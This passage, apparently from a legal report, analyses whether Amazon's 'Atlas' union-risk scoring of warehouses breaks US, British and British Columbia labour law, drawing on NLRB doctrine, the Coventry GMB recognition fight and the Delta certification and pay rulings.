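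The first reading would help workers more, but they would still have to show that a reasonable person would find the scoring intimidating. Most people would be alarmed to learn that their manager had logged their union card, but might be much less troubled that their building had scored 223 out of 900 because of turnover and broken equipment.

Covert monitoring is also hard to prove. Frerick and colleagues point out that it is particularly hard when an automated tool's design puts organisers at a disadvantage without any manager choosing to target them.

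The publicity of 2026 changes the position somewhat, because workers who read about Atlas may now be more reluctant to post a complaint or accept a union card. But *Flexsteel* concerns what employees would assume from something the employer said to them, and Amazon did not announce Atlas to its workers. It handed over documents in litigation, and a union gave them to reporters. The Board might reasonably hesitate to blame Amazon for an impression that its opponents spread, particularly as the company has publicly denied tracking individuals.

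Workers would have a better claim about Amazon's conduct since the disclosure because, if Amazon still logs card signings, it now knows that its workers have reason to fear it. Amazon could reduce that fear by saying how it learned of the "internal activists" at LDJ5 and whether it has their names, neither of which its general denial covers.

### The General Counsel's memo and its withdrawal

Some of these difficulties led Abruzzo to issue memo GC 23-02 on 31 October 2022. The General Counsel decides which charges the agency prosecutes but does not decide the cases. She could therefore restate existing law and tell her staff to enforce it, but she had to persuade the Board to adopt anything new.

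She proposed that the Board presume a violation if an employer's surveillance and management practices, viewed as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity. The employer could respond that it had a legitimate business need and no less harmful way to meet it. The Board would then weigh that need against the workers' rights. Even an employer whose need outweighed those rights would have to tell its workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances required secrecy. The NLRB stressed this disclosure duty when it announced the memo.

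Under the presumption, Amazon would have had to explain why it needed to record card signings to find out where workers wanted better equipment. The disclosure duty might have mattered even more, because Amazon would have had to describe the model to its American workers before a union in British Columbia obtained the file. However, Atlas might not have triggered the presumption, because Abruzzo was chiefly worried about wearable devices, constant recording and a pace of work so fast that people could not talk to each other, and a monthly ranking of sites involves none of these.

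The Board did not adopt the framework. The NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* shows that the agency withdrew GC 23-02 on 14 February 2025, after the change of administration. The NLRB memo that withdrew it also rescinded a batch of others. DLA Piper (2025) told employers to expect less scrutiny of electronic monitoring, "if any", and noted that such memos are not binding.

The withdrawal therefore did not change the case law, since *Woolworth*, *Flexsteel* and the rule about Facebook posts did not depend on the memo. It did make the agency less likely to bring a difficult case about software. That is a serious practical problem, because workers cannot sue under the Act themselves and cannot appeal to a court if the General Counsel declines to prosecute. Anyone filing a charge over Atlas would have to persuade an office that has dropped the theory best suited to it, and the Board's present capacity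 to decide cases is a further problem.

### The Whole Foods map and the Missouri charge

The Whole Foods heat map came to light in 2020 and covered all 510 of the chain's stores. Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* reports, from documents seen by Business Insider, that the company grouped its measures into "external risks", "store risks" and "team member sentiment". The map also tracked local unemployment and poverty. Whole Foods wrote that it designed the map "to identify stores at risk of unionisation" and to send resources there to deal with problems early.

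Like Amazon, Whole Foods presented its scoring as a way to direct help to the sites that needed it most, though it was perhaps more open about its aim. It told Business Insider that an "overwhelming majority" of its staff preferred a direct relationship with the company to a union, and that its open-door policy let it respond to their needs.

There is no sign of a legal ruling on the map. In September 2020, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group in Washington, called on the Board to adopt a new policy prohibiting certain kinds of surveillance and their use against unions, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal. Frerick and colleagues, who still use the map as an example in 2026, mention no decision about it. The lack of a ruling does not mean that the Board approved the map, since the Board can act only if someone files a charge.

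Workers at Amazon's St Peters warehouse, near St Louis, brought a charge before the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). According to a Guardian report reposted by RNA News, they accused the company of using "intrusive algorithms" to monitor and deter organising. Rayfield (2024) connected the charge with Abruzzo's memo, which was then still in force. The NLRB (2024) docket shows that the Missouri Workers Center filed the charge on 20 May 2024, alleging coercive surveillance. That October the case was still open, and the signed charge was the only document listed. No ruling has come to light since. The case may have ended in a withdrawal, dismissal or settlement, none of which would set a precedent.

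Even if the Missouri workers had won, their case might not have settled whether Atlas is lawful, because they knew Amazon was recording them. They also relied on a legal theory that the agency has since abandoned.

More traditional complaints have been more successful. HR Dive reports that an administrative law judge ruled against Amazon for telling off-duty employees to leave its car parks while they were seeking co-workers' support, and one of the incidents took place outside the same St Peters warehouse. A judge can decide such a case from what a manager said and where the employees were.

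Other surveillance charges are pending or were until recently. The NLRB's *Amazon.com Service, LLC* (2025) lists a July 2025 charge at Hopewell Junction, New York, which alleges coercive surveillance and unlawful discipline. The public entry does not describe the surveillance, so there is no reason to assume it involved Atlas.

### The six-month limit

Under section 10(b) of the Act, the agency cannot pursue an unfair labour practice that occurred more than six months before someone filed a charge and served it on the employer. The Atlas spreadsheets use data from 2024, so a charge about them alone would ordinarily be too late.

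There are two ways around this time limit. One is that the Board generally starts counting only when the workers or their union have clear notice of the violation, which protects people who could not have known about it. If Sagan's report of 1 June 2026, the first in the press on the site rankings, counted as notice, the period ended at the start of December. If the period began with Fong's article of 14 September, it runs until the middle of March 2027. Amazon could argue that any union that followed the hearings in British Columbia had notice even earlier. Its opponents could reply that neither a tribunal hearing in Canada nor an article in a business publication gives clear notice to a warehouse worker in Michigan.

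It is safer to challenge recent conduct. If Amazon scored an American site or logged a union card within the past six months, that conduct has its own deadline for a charge, and the 2024 documents could serve as background. In *Local Lodge No. 1424 v. NLRB* (1960), the Supreme Court allowed the Board to use older events to explain what an employer did within the six-month period, but did not allow a charge to succeed if the recent conduct was unlawful only because of an older violation that nobody had challenged in time.

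### The duty to report spending

Section 203 of the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 might require Amazon to disclose some of what it spent on Atlas. It covers spending to obtain information about the activities of employees or a union "in connection with a labor dispute involving such employer", as well as spending meant to interfere with the right to organise. Employers report this spending to the Department of Labor on Form LM-10, which is public. According to the department's guidance, which Abruzzo quotes, reportable spending includes surveillance technology, the time spent operating it and the analysis of the information it produces. The six-month limit in the National Labor Relations Act does not apply to these reports.

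The definition of a labour dispute is broad and includes disagreements about whether a union should represent workers. A strike site such as Pontiac would probably qualify, but a Tier 5 warehouse with no organising and no particular grievance probably would not. The duty also applies to one dispute at a time, so it is an awkward fit for a single system that scores hundreds of buildings.

Three exceptions could also help Amazon:

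- An employer need not report spending on information that it uses only for court, arbitration or agency proceedings.
- It need not report the ordinary pay of its regular officers, supervisors and employees. If Amazon's own staff built and run Atlas, this could remove most of the cost, although the department's guidance on operating time suggests that it reads the exception narrowly.
- An employer need not report an arrangement under which a consultant or lawyer only gives it advice.

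The exception for advice has been especially useful to employers. Frerick and colleagues cite a 2016 Department of Labor estimate that narrowing the exception would raise employer reports from 957 to 2,777 and consultant reports from 387 to 4,194. They add that many who must report do not, and that enforcement is weak.

A missing LM-10 report would not make the surveillance itself unlawful. The report could still be worth pursuing, because it would show what Amazon bought and from whom. But the department relies on Board findings when it enforces these rules, according to Abruzzo, so a union might have to win its unfair labour practice case first.

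### The facts that would decide a case

The most important evidence would be the instructions Amazon gave managers in the United States about recording union cards, and the entries those managers made. If the entries name workers, or came from managers who had changed their routine to look for cards, Amazon would struggle to defend the entries. The keywords it searched for on Reddit and Voice of the Associate would help show whether it was looking for broken equipment or for organisers.

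The Board would also need to know when each practice began, because an employer can generally continue a practice it adopted before any organising. It would also need to know whether Amazon did anything to workers after a site's score fell. At LDJ5, for instance, this would mean checking whether managers moved the "internal activists", questioned them or changed their shifts in the weeks after Amazon marked the site "Risk Increase". Any of those steps would give workers a conventional claim, with Atlas as evidence of what Amazon knew.

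Amazon holds much of this information, and a document may not be enough to prove why the company wanted it. Northeast lost largely because the Board believed Golden, a manager who had heard the programme's purpose from her superiors. If no one at Amazon can give similar testimony, and the entries came from public rallies and ordinary conversations on the warehouse floor, Amazon would probably win.

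## Whether Atlas breaches British protections for union members

Unlike the United States and Canada, Britain has no general ban on employers interfering with union organising. Parliament has instead forbidden particular acts, such as sacking someone for joining a union, and a worker who complains must show that the employer's conduct was one of them. Scoring a warehouse is not on that list, so, based on the published documents, Atlas probably does not breach British labour law by itself. However, a worker in Coventry or Sutton Coldfield could use it as evidence of Amazon's motive for another act.

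### The 1992 Act

The main protections are in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Workers enforce most of these protections in employment tribunals. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides whether an employer must recognise a union for bargaining, deals with misconduct in recognition ballots.

Section 145A bars an employer from making a worker an offer "for the sole or main purpose" of inducing them not to be a union member, in the wording quoted by Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *‘Out of control’ Amazon UK accused of deploying QR codes*. A Coventry worker would first have to prove that there was an offer, perhaps of a better shift or a cash payment. Amazon would then have to show what its purpose was. A labour score is not itself an offer, but if a manager made such an offer soon after the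 site entered Tier 1, the ranking could help to show that the manager had the union in mind.

Section 145B forbids offers that would take workers' terms out of collective bargaining. It protects members of a union that is still seeking recognition, so it could apply to GMB members in Coventry. However, in *Kostal UK Ltd v Dunkley* (2021), the Supreme Court required a real possibility that bargaining would otherwise have settled the terms. That is hard to show at a warehouse where Amazon has never bargained. A low score followed by a sudden pay offer would look suspicious, but the worker would still have to show that bargaining could have settled the terms.

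Under section 146, an employer may not subject a worker "as an individual" to a detriment in order to keep them out of a union or penalise them for taking part in one. The worker must prove the detriment, and the employer must show the purpose of its action. Tribunals generally ask whether a reasonable worker would or might feel disadvantaged. Garfield Hylton, the GMB member in Coventry who objected to Atlas, could say he feels disadvantaged. But the score covers about 3,000 people, both members and non-members, so it is difficult to argue that it disadvantages any one of them as an individual. A secret file on Hylton's own union work would target him as an individual, but nobody has shown that Amazon keeps one.

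*Oral evidence* (2024), the record of a House of Commons Business and Trade Committee hearing on 17 December 2024, contains an allegation much closer to what section 146 covers. Antonia Bance, a Labour MP, said that a Coventry worker returned to lighter duties after a heart attack, and that Amazon then withdrew those duties because of the worker's union activities. Jennifer Kearney, Amazon's HR director for the UK and Ireland, called such claims "unrecognisable", and Amazon agreed to look into individual cases. If the allegation is true, the worker suffered a clear detriment, and Amazon would have to explain why. The Tier 1 ranking would show that someone at Amazon was worried about the union at Coventry, but not that this worker's manager shared the worry or had seen the ranking.

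Section 152 makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason was the employee's union membership or activities. It protects employees, but not other workers, from their first day in the job. Amazon lists "staffing decisions" as one use of its tiers, so a labour score could matter here if those decisions included choosing whom to dismiss. An employee would need to link the score to their own dismissal. If Amazon closed a whole warehouse because of its score, a tribunal might well treat redundancy as the reason for the dismissals.

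Under Schedule A1, once a recognition ballot is under way, neither side may use an "unfair practice" to influence the result. Unfair practices include paying for votes, threatening or disciplining voters, pressing them to reveal how they will vote and exerting undue influence. Estimating the mood of workers in a building from complaints made there is not an unfair practice. If Amazon had used Atlas to decide which workers to threaten, the threat would be the unfair practice, and the Atlas records would be evidence of planning.

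### Blacklists

The ban on blacklists is the British rule that most resembles a ban on Atlas. In 2009 the data protection regulator seized files on more than 3,000 construction workers, which building firms had paid to consult before hiring. The government responded with the Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010. These forbid anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a "prohibited list", which has two elements:

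- It contains details of people who are or have been union members, or who take part or have taken part in union activities.
- Someone compiled it with a view to employers or employment agencies using it to discriminate, in recruitment or in how they treat workers, on grounds of union membership or activities.

A spreadsheet can be a list under the regulations, which include any index or set of items, electronic or otherwise, but the Atlas ranking may not contain the required details of union members. The phrase "active organising campaign", which Novara Media reports for Coventry, describes a place where union members work but gives no details of any of them. MyLawyer's *Trade union blacklists* describes the present ban as one on lists "containing names". The regulations use the slightly wider word "details", which might cover a badge number or a job title that only one person holds. A note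 about "internal activists" on the night shift might identify someone at a very small site, but could hardly do so among 3,000 people.

A tribunal would probably find that the ranking fails the regulations' first condition, and would not consider the rest. GMB could argue that a ranking of buildings serves the same purpose as a list of names, because Amazon can put pressure on everyone at a site where the union is strong. That is a reasonable objection to the regulations, but it does not change what they cover.

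Amazon's log of "employee relations events" is a more plausible blacklist. If a Coventry manager recorded who had joined GMB or spoken at a rally, the log would contain details of members and activists. A claimant would still have to address the log's purpose, because employers can lawfully hold lists of union members, for instance to deduct subscriptions from pay. Amazon would say it keeps the log to plan resources and resolve grievances.

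The regulations make purpose easier to prove, because if the facts would allow a court to infer a breach, the employer has to show that there was none. A person on a prohibited list can also sue in the ordinary courts for breach of the regulations, even if they haven't lost a job, and can ask for an order to stop the list being used. So a Coventry worker who found their name in the log, beside a note about moving union supporters to other shifts, would have a strong case.

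### Lists made by predictive technology

Several legal publishers describe the Employment Rights Act 2025 as if it dealt with software like Atlas. Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections* includes "lists created by predictive technology" in what the measures will cover. In *A new era of industrial relations under the Employment Rights Act 2025*, DWF expects secondary legislation in 2027 to cover lists generated by artificial intelligence.

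The wording of the Act is narrower. Section 67 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) mentions neither predictive technology nor artificial intelligence. It amends the minister's power, in the Employment Relations Act 1999, to make regulations on blacklists. It does so in three ways:

- It removes the words "by employers or employment agencies", so that a ban on compiling lists can extend to lists meant for other users.
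- It lets the minister prohibit the use of lists containing "details of members of trade unions", or of people "who have taken part in the activities of trade unions", "for the purposes of discrimination". The minister can also prohibit selling or supplying a list for that use.
- It lets regulations treat a person "who causes another person to do something" as having done it.

Section 67 has been in force since 18 February 2026, but it only lets the minister make new regulations. The 2010 Regulations remain the law until new ones replace or amend them. The government's timetable, *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), schedules the wider protections for 2027, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reports that a consultation on the details is still to come.

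Amazon can currently argue that it did not compile its records in order to discriminate. New regulations could remove that defence by banning the use of a list to discriminate, whatever its original purpose. MyLawyer gives the example of a list that an AI system compiles for one purpose and someone later sells or uses for another.

But the amended power still covers only lists of members and of people who have taken part in union activities. If software correctly infers from a worker's posts that they belong to GMB, the result is a detail about a member. Someone it predicts will join next spring, however, is not yet a member and may not have taken part in any union activities. A forecast about a site is even further from the wording. The minister may want to cover forecasts, but regulations that went beyond the power in the 1999 Act could be challenged in court. Banning union-risk scores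 for sites may therefore require another Act of Parliament.

The provision on causing someone else to act could matter because it is not publicly known which Amazon company built Atlas or who runs it. If a team in the United States compiled a list of British union members at the request of Amazon's British managers, regulations under section 67 could make the British company responsible.

### Article 11

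Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to form and join trade unions. Hylton could not sue Amazon for breaching it, because the Human Rights Act 1998 binds public authorities and Amazon is a private company. Article 11 still affects private employers indirectly, because the state must give workers adequate protection against their employers, and British courts must read statutes in line with the Convention where the wording allows.

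In *Wilson and Palmer v United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had violated Article 11 by allowing employers to give pay rises to staff who gave up union representation. Parliament responded in 2004 by adding the inducement provisions, sections 145A and 145B, to the 1992 Act.

Osborne Clarke describes a more recent example, *Secretary of State for Business and Trade v Mercer* (2024), in which the Supreme Court found that section 146 gave no protection against penalties short of dismissal for people who took part in a lawful strike, and that this was incompatible with Article 11. The court did not read that protection into the section but left the change to Parliament, which created a new right in section 76 of the 2025 Act. Employers may not subject a worker as an individual to a "detriment of a prescribed description" for the sole or main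 purpose of deterring or punishing protected industrial action. According to Osborne Clarke, the right was due to take effect on 30 October 2026.

The new right could help strikers at both British Tier 1 sites, but only if Amazon took action against them. A claimant could also argue that British law breaches Article 11 by allowing employers to monitor organisers in secret. That argument would be fairly strong if Amazon kept files on named people, but weak for a score that covers a whole building. The government would reply that workers already have data protection rights. Even if the claim succeeded, the court might only declare the law incompatible with Article 11, as happened in Mercer's case, and make no order against the employer.

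### What Amazon did at Coventry

Many of these claims depend on Amazon's purpose, so its record at Coventry matters at least as much as its spreadsheet. British tribunals have no equivalent of section 8(c), the American rule that keeps an employer's opinions out of evidence. A tribunal could therefore consider Amazon's remark that higher scores are "better" and everything its managers told workers about GMB.

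GMB first applied for recognition in 2023. Amanda Gearing, a senior organiser for the union, told the Business and Trade Committee that GMB then had about 750 members among 1,400 workers, and that Amazon "flooded" the warehouse with another 1,400. Bance said the workforce had reached 2,749 within 27 days. On those figures, GMB's share fell from just over half to about 27 percent. The union withdrew its application.

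Amazon disputes the starting figure of 1,400. Kearney told MPs that the number was GMB's and that Amazon had never reported it. Her colleague Stuart Morgan said that Coventry supplies other warehouses, so its busy periods come at different times from the sales. Kearney agreed to send the committee the real numbers. They would be useful evidence, because a rise of a few hundred could easily be seasonal, while a doubling in under a month would need more explanation.

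GMB applied again for recognition in March 2024. Personnel Today reported that the CAC found more than a third of the workers were members and allowed a vote. In July, 49.5 percent of the 2,600 people who voted supported recognition, and the union lost by 28 votes. Foxglove's *The first British legal challenge against Amazon’s union-busting kicked off this week* (2025) gives the margin as 15, which is probably the number of people who would have had to change sides for the union to win.

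Gearing read MPs some of the messages workers had seen during the campaign. Screens around the building showed messages such as "Why pay for something you already have?" On a staff noticeboard in Amazon's phone app, the general manager wrote that if GMB won recognition, Amazon could not guarantee Coventry workers the October pay rise that other centres would get. When someone asked whether the site would close, he replied that the question did not have "a simple yes or no" answer. Gearing also said that managers took down pro-union posts quickly but left anti-union ones up for weeks.

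The message about pay is the most serious of these. A British union could call it a threat of detriment, and that complaint would resemble the one about pay that Unifor won at Delta. Amazon answers, as the general manager did at the time, that an employer has to negotiate pay with a recognised union, so nobody could promise a rise by October. That is partly true, but an employer that wanted to pay the rise could have offered to agree it with GMB early.

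Amazon told MPs that the ballot was free and fair. Kearney said managers were answering workers' questions and correcting misinformation, and that GMB had screens, a table and 84 sessions of 45 minutes each. Gearing said every worker had seven one-hour sessions with managers and one session with the union. Both accounts may be accurate, since a union would need about 84 sessions to meet 3,000 people once each in groups of 36.

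Morgan added that nobody made a formal complaint within the time allowed. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2024) is consistent with this, as it lists only a decision to accept the application and a decision on recognition. The lack of a complaint is some evidence that the campaign was fair, because GMB had lawyers throughout. But it is not proof, because under the rules of the time a union had to complain by the first working day after voting ended and show that the practice had changed, or was likely to change, someone's vote.

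Before the ballot, Amazon put up QR codes that generated an email asking GMB to cancel the worker's membership. Foxglove, a non-profit supporting the claimants, says the codes were on every canteen table and in every toilet cubicle. GMB's inducement claim began with five workers. Foxglove counted 878 by May 2025, and HR Magazine's *Amazon faces union-busting legal challenge for QR code ploy* puts the number at more than 900. TheBusinessDesk's *Amazon faces tribunal over union vote dispute* reports a possible payout of £5m, or about £5,700 for each of the 878.

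The claim may depend on whether a QR code is an "offer". GMB's *Amazon workers score big win in legal case* (2025) reports that on 6 May 2025 the judge refused a request by Amazon's lawyers for a separate hearing on that point, so that the tribunal would hear all the evidence together. The decision, which GMB called a big win, was procedural. The next hearing was due on 19 December 2025, and no ruling on the claim itself has come to light since.

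Amazon's lawyers can reasonably argue that it made no offer, because an offer usually means proposing to give someone something, and Amazon gave workers nothing for leaving GMB except an easier way to do it. The claimants could reply that the convenience was the offer, or that Parliament meant "offer" to cover any invitation to leave a union. Evidence about Atlas would not help them establish either point. It could help show Amazon's purpose, but a code that cancels a union membership already makes that fairly obvious.

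In its public statement, Amazon defended the ballot but not the codes. A spokesperson told TheBusinessDesk that the independent body overseeing the vote had reported no irregularities, that turnout was 86 percent, and that GMB had access to the site. None of this rebuts the inducement claim, because an employer can breach section 145A even if the count is fair.

At the December 2024 hearing, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked what proportion of Amazon's roughly 100 British locations had "union engagement". Kearney said she could not answer because "We do not currently, nor will we ever, track union membership". Yet Amazon's Atlas data from that year put two British sites in Tier 1.

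Kearney's answer could still be literally true, given the distinction between sites and individual members that Amazon later described to Breese. But she answered Maynard's question about engagement by talking about membership. If she knew of Atlas, she left out Amazon's most relevant tool. Nothing published shows that she knew, and as HR director for the UK and Ireland she may never have seen a model that others in the company ran.

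Kearney also told MPs that workers' answers to the survey questions on their devices are anonymous. That supports Amazon's claim that it does not follow individuals, if nobody at Amazon can trace an answer to the person who gave it.

Neither Kearney nor Morgan could tell MPs the formal reason for 37 days of strikes at Coventry, and they promised to write back. Gearing said the strikes were mainly about pay, which had been £10 an hour when they began. If Amazon uses Atlas to learn where workers need support, it is odd that two HR directors could not name the main grievance at a site with so much industrial action. They may not have prepared for the question, so their failure to answer is weak evidence about the purpose of Atlas, but a claimant's lawyer would probably raise it.

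### Other changes under the 2025 Act

The Act makes it easier for GMB to try again. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade last updated its timetable on 22 October 2026 (*Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act*, 2026). Most of the dates below come from Osborne Clarke. The date for unfair practices comes from the April version of the government's timetable, and DavidsonMorris (2026) reported the date for tribunal claims in July.

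| Change | Date | Effect at a site like Coventry |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler recognition process | In force 6 April 2026 | Hiring after a union applies no longer dilutes its share of the workforce |
| Longer time limit for tribunal claims | Planned for 1 October 2026 | Workers have six months to claim instead of three |
| Wider rules on unfair practices | Planned for October 2026 | The rules apply from the day the CAC accepts an application |
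| Union access to workplaces | In force 30 October 2026 | GMB can ask to meet and recruit workers without waiting for a ballot |
| Written statement of the right to join a union | Expected 1 January 2027 | Amazon must tell its workers about the right |

The new recognition rules would have helped GMB in 2023, when its application failed because headcount rose. They would have made less difference in 2024, when GMB lost because it did not have a majority of those voting, which it would still need. The Act removed the requirement that at least 40 percent of the whole workforce vote in favour, but GMB had already met it with about 43 percent (49.5 percent of an 86 percent turnout). The wider rules on unfair practices might have mattered more, because Gearing said that five of the managers' seven sessions took place before the union got into the building.

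Unions' new right of access is the largest practical change. Morgan told MPs that unions had no access at Amazon outside a ballot, except to accompany a member to a meeting. Under the new right, an employer has 15 working days to respond to a request, and either side can go to the CAC if they cannot agree terms. An employer that breaks an access agreement can face a penalty of up to £75,000 for a first breach and £500,000 for a third. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that Google made an access agreement with Prospect within days of the right taking effect.

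Requesting access also has a drawback for organisers. The union has to name the site and the workers it wants to meet, so Amazon learns where a campaign is starting. Nothing in the 1992 Act would stop Amazon from entering that information in Atlas. The model might then be less useful to Amazon, since the union would be announcing its own plans.

Claims about anything that happened in 2024 are now out of time under either period. A tribunal can accept a late claim if it was not reasonably practicable to bring it sooner and the worker then acted within a reasonable time. Hylton and his colleagues could say that they had no way of knowing about Atlas until the press reported on the British sites in October 2026, but that explanation gets weaker the longer they wait.

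### What disclosure would settle

The records that Amazon's managers made about Coventry and Sutton Coldfield are the most important evidence. If the records name GMB members, Amazon would have to answer a blacklisting claim and explain what the names were for. The claim would almost certainly fail if the records contain only totals and building codes.

If Coventry entered Tier 1 before Amazon put up the QR codes, and the same people worked on the ranking and the codes, the ranking would support the inducement claim as evidence of Amazon's purpose. Amazon's staffing records for 2023 would show how many people it hired after GMB applied and who approved the hiring. It would also help to know whether British managers saw the scores, since they could not have acted on scores they never saw.

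A tribunal can order Amazon to hand over relevant documents only after someone has brought a claim. If the QR-code case is still open, the claimants could ask for the Atlas records there, though Amazon would probably object that a site score is irrelevant to a dispute about a canteen poster. Otherwise, a tribunal would examine the model only if a worker had suffered something specific, such as a lost shift or a warning.

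## Whether union-risk scoring is an unfair labour practice in Canada

In British Columbia, a union could argue that Atlas unlawfully interferes with organising, and it might not have to prove that Amazon was hostile to unions. No Canadian labour board appears to have ruled on that argument. The British Columbia board kept the Atlas documents out of the Delta case, and its rulings there concern the steps Amazon took to defeat the union. Those rulings suggest that a complaint about Atlas would be strong if the scores, or the records behind them, helped Amazon take those steps.

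### The law in three provinces

David Doorey, a professor of work law at York University, notes in *How Three Simple Labor Laws Helped Unions Organize Amazon, UBER* (2025) that labour relations in Canada fall mainly under provincial law. Federal law covers banks, airlines, telephone companies and a few other industries, but not ordinary warehouses. A complaint about Atlas would therefore go to the labour board of the province where the warehouse is. A win in British Columbia would not bind Ontario's board but might persuade it, since lawyers cite decisions from other provinces. For example, Unifor relied on a 1979 Ontario case about the retailer Radio Shack when it argued about Amazon's bargaining at Delta, British Columbia.

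British Columbia's statute is the Labour Relations Code. Five of its rules matter here:

- Section 6(1) forbids an employer to interfere with the formation, selection or administration of a union.
- Section 6(3)(a) forbids it to dismiss, transfer or otherwise discriminate against people because they belong to a union or are organising one.
- Section 6(3)(d) forbids it to use threats, penalties, promises or pay rises to persuade workers to stay out of a union.
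- Section 9 forbids coercion or intimidation that could reasonably have the effect of making someone join a union or keep out of one.
- Section 45(1)(b) stops an employer from changing pay and conditions for a period after the board certifies a union.

None of these mentions surveillance, but section 6(1) is broad enough to include it.

Union cards matter more in British Columbia than in most of North America because the board can certify a union without a vote if at least 55 percent of the workers have signed. Doorey counts only five of Canada's 11 labour jurisdictions as allowing this. An employer that learns of card signing early has time to push the union's share below the threshold by hiring more people, which the board found Amazon tried to do at Delta. Canadian labour boards also keep signers' names from the employer so that it cannot punish them. A manager's log of card signings could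 undo that protection if it contains names.

The provinces differ on what an employer may say about unions. Section 8 of the British Columbia Code protects statements of fact and reasonably held opinions about the employer's business. The Ontario and Alberta statutes protect an employer's "views" in general, as long as the employer does not use coercion, intimidation, threats, promises or undue influence. Amazon probably had this difference in mind when it told managers, in the documents Sagan describes, that employers in Alberta and Ontario can share their opinions on unions more readily.

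Amazon's reading seems fair. The statement that unions are not the best choice for its employees is plainly a view, so a manager in Ontario may express it if it carries no threat. In British Columbia, Amazon would have to present it as an opinion about its own business and show that it reasonably holds that opinion. Even in Ontario, a manager could not add that the warehouse might close.

These rules would not help Amazon defend the scoring, because recording that someone has signed a card does not express a view. But they affect how useful a score is. A union at an Ontario or Alberta warehouse generally has to win a vote, which gives the employer time to campaign. Amazon can use a ranking of sites to decide where to start.

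### How Unifor won certification at Delta

Unifor Local 114 applied to represent the Delta workers on 21 May 2024, according to its *Unfair Labour Practice Complaint* (2025), which concerns pay. Gurleen Sahota, a vice-chair of the board, certified the union on 10 July 2025 after finding that Amazon had broken the Code in two ways.

Amazon had hired people it did not need. Doorey points to messages in which managers discussed how to justify taking on 50 to 100 workers immediately. The North Star's *Workers unionize at Delta BC Amazon warehouse* (2025) quotes the board's finding that the hiring had "both the impact and purpose" of impeding the organising drive. Sahota could rely on the managers' own discussion of the hiring to establish that purpose, rather than infer it from Amazon's general attitude to unions, but nobody has yet produced comparable messages about Atlas.

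Amazon had also "bombarded" workers, in the board's word, with posters, videos, phone calls, emails and one-to-one conversations. Sahota also found implied threats that workers might lose existing benefits, and improper inducements, so Amazon was only partly right when it later told the board that the problem had been the volume of its messages and not their content.

Labour boards usually count cards or hold a vote to find out whether workers want a union. Sahota decided that Amazon had made both unreliable and that, as The Tyee's *Delta Workers Win Union Amazon Unfair Tactics Slammed* (2025) quotes her, "no other remedy" would deal with the consequences or deter Amazon enough. Certifying a union on these grounds is called remedial certification, and it is rare. Canadian Lawyer's *BC labour board’s certification of Amazon union represents rare move for province* counts 13 such orders in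 British Columbia between 2014 and 2024.

Amazon asked the board to reconsider and lost in August 2025. According to iNFOnews' *Amazon’s bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers’ unionization rejected*, the panel saw "a deliberate decision by the employer" to enlarge its staff. The panel compared padding the employee list to a union handing in fraudulent membership cards, and called it an attempt to "frustrate or defeat the Code itself".

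Amazon then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the board's decision. The court reviews the decision without rehearing the case, and on matters within the board's expertise it can intervene only if the decision was patently unreasonable. This helps to explain why Unifor's lawyer, Colin Gusikoski, told The Logic that judicial review is "rarely successful". The challenge was still pending in June 2026, and no judgment has come to light since. The certification has meanwhile remained in force.

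Amazon had to know about the drive before it could hire people to defeat it, but the breaches the board later listed were all things Amazon did with that knowledge: hiring those people, sending messages, sending in managers and offering inducements. This makes the Delta decision harder to use against Atlas, because it doesn't show that gathering the knowledge was itself unlawful.

### The pay ruling

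Amazon had raised pay at Delta every autumn, by $1.20 an hour in 2022, $1.30 in 2023 and $1.50 in 2024, according to Unifor Local 114. In September 2025, during the week when the union held its first meetings in the warehouse under the board's order, managers announced that there would be no raise, citing the "statutory freeze" on conditions after certification. Amazon told workers at its New Westminster warehouse, in the same metropolitan area, that they would get raises of $2.05 or $2.85 an hour, depending on their grade. The union argued that the law did not prevent a raise at Delta, since Amazon had paid the 2024 raise during an earlier freeze, while the certification application was pending.

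Vice-chair Jonathan Hanvelt of the BC Labour Relations Board agreed that Amazon had broken the Code. In his letter of 13 February 2026, *Amazon Canada Fulfillment Services, ULC -and- Unifor, Local 114* (2026), he ordered the company to give Delta workers the same increases as those at its other sites in the area, backdated to 2025. Unifor expected this to cost Amazon more than $1 million, or about $1,250 for each of some 800 workers.

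Hanvelt found that Amazon had breached only section 45(1)(b), which freezes pay and conditions. He had split the case with the union's agreement and left the allegations of interference, discrimination and coercion for later. Unifor's president, Lana Payne, said the decision confirmed that Amazon had broken the law by "singling out unionized workers for unfair treatment". Her statement goes somewhat further than the decision letter. Amazon has since pointed out that the board made no finding of anti-union animus on pay.

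Atlas could matter most to the undecided part of this complaint. Unifor Local 114 alleges that Amazon used pay to turn workers against the union, and the unusually large rises elsewhere are part of its case. If labour scores at New Westminster fell in the summer of 2025, and the people who set pay had seen them, that would suggest Amazon was paying to keep the union out. If nobody who set pay had seen the scores, or they were steady, Amazon's explanation that it was simply cautious about the freeze would be more credible. The published spreadsheets use 2024 data, so they cannot be used to settle this.

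### The ruling on the documents

Unifor offered the board four internal Amazon documents as evidence of anti-union animus and wanted to question an Amazon witness about them. In May 2026 the board upheld Amazon's objection that the documents were irrelevant, because the complaints had not raised training as an issue.

Unifor's argument was better than the result suggests. Evidence of motive doesn't have to concern the conduct in the complaint. If a worker says that a manager fired her for organising, the manager's email about hating unions is relevant even though she hasn't complained about the email. Unifor likewise offered the slides to explain Amazon's conduct, so the fact that the complaints didn't cover training is only a partial answer to its argument.

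Still, the board had reason to be wary of the slides. Amazon wrote them for managers in British Columbia and elsewhere in Canada, while the complaints concerned particular acts at Delta. Unifor would have needed to show that the people responsible for those acts had used the slides or shared their purpose. Otherwise the hearing could have turned into an inquiry into Amazon's training and forced Amazon to defend conduct that nobody had accused it of. The slides might also have added little to Unifor's case, since an employer may lawfully dislike unions.

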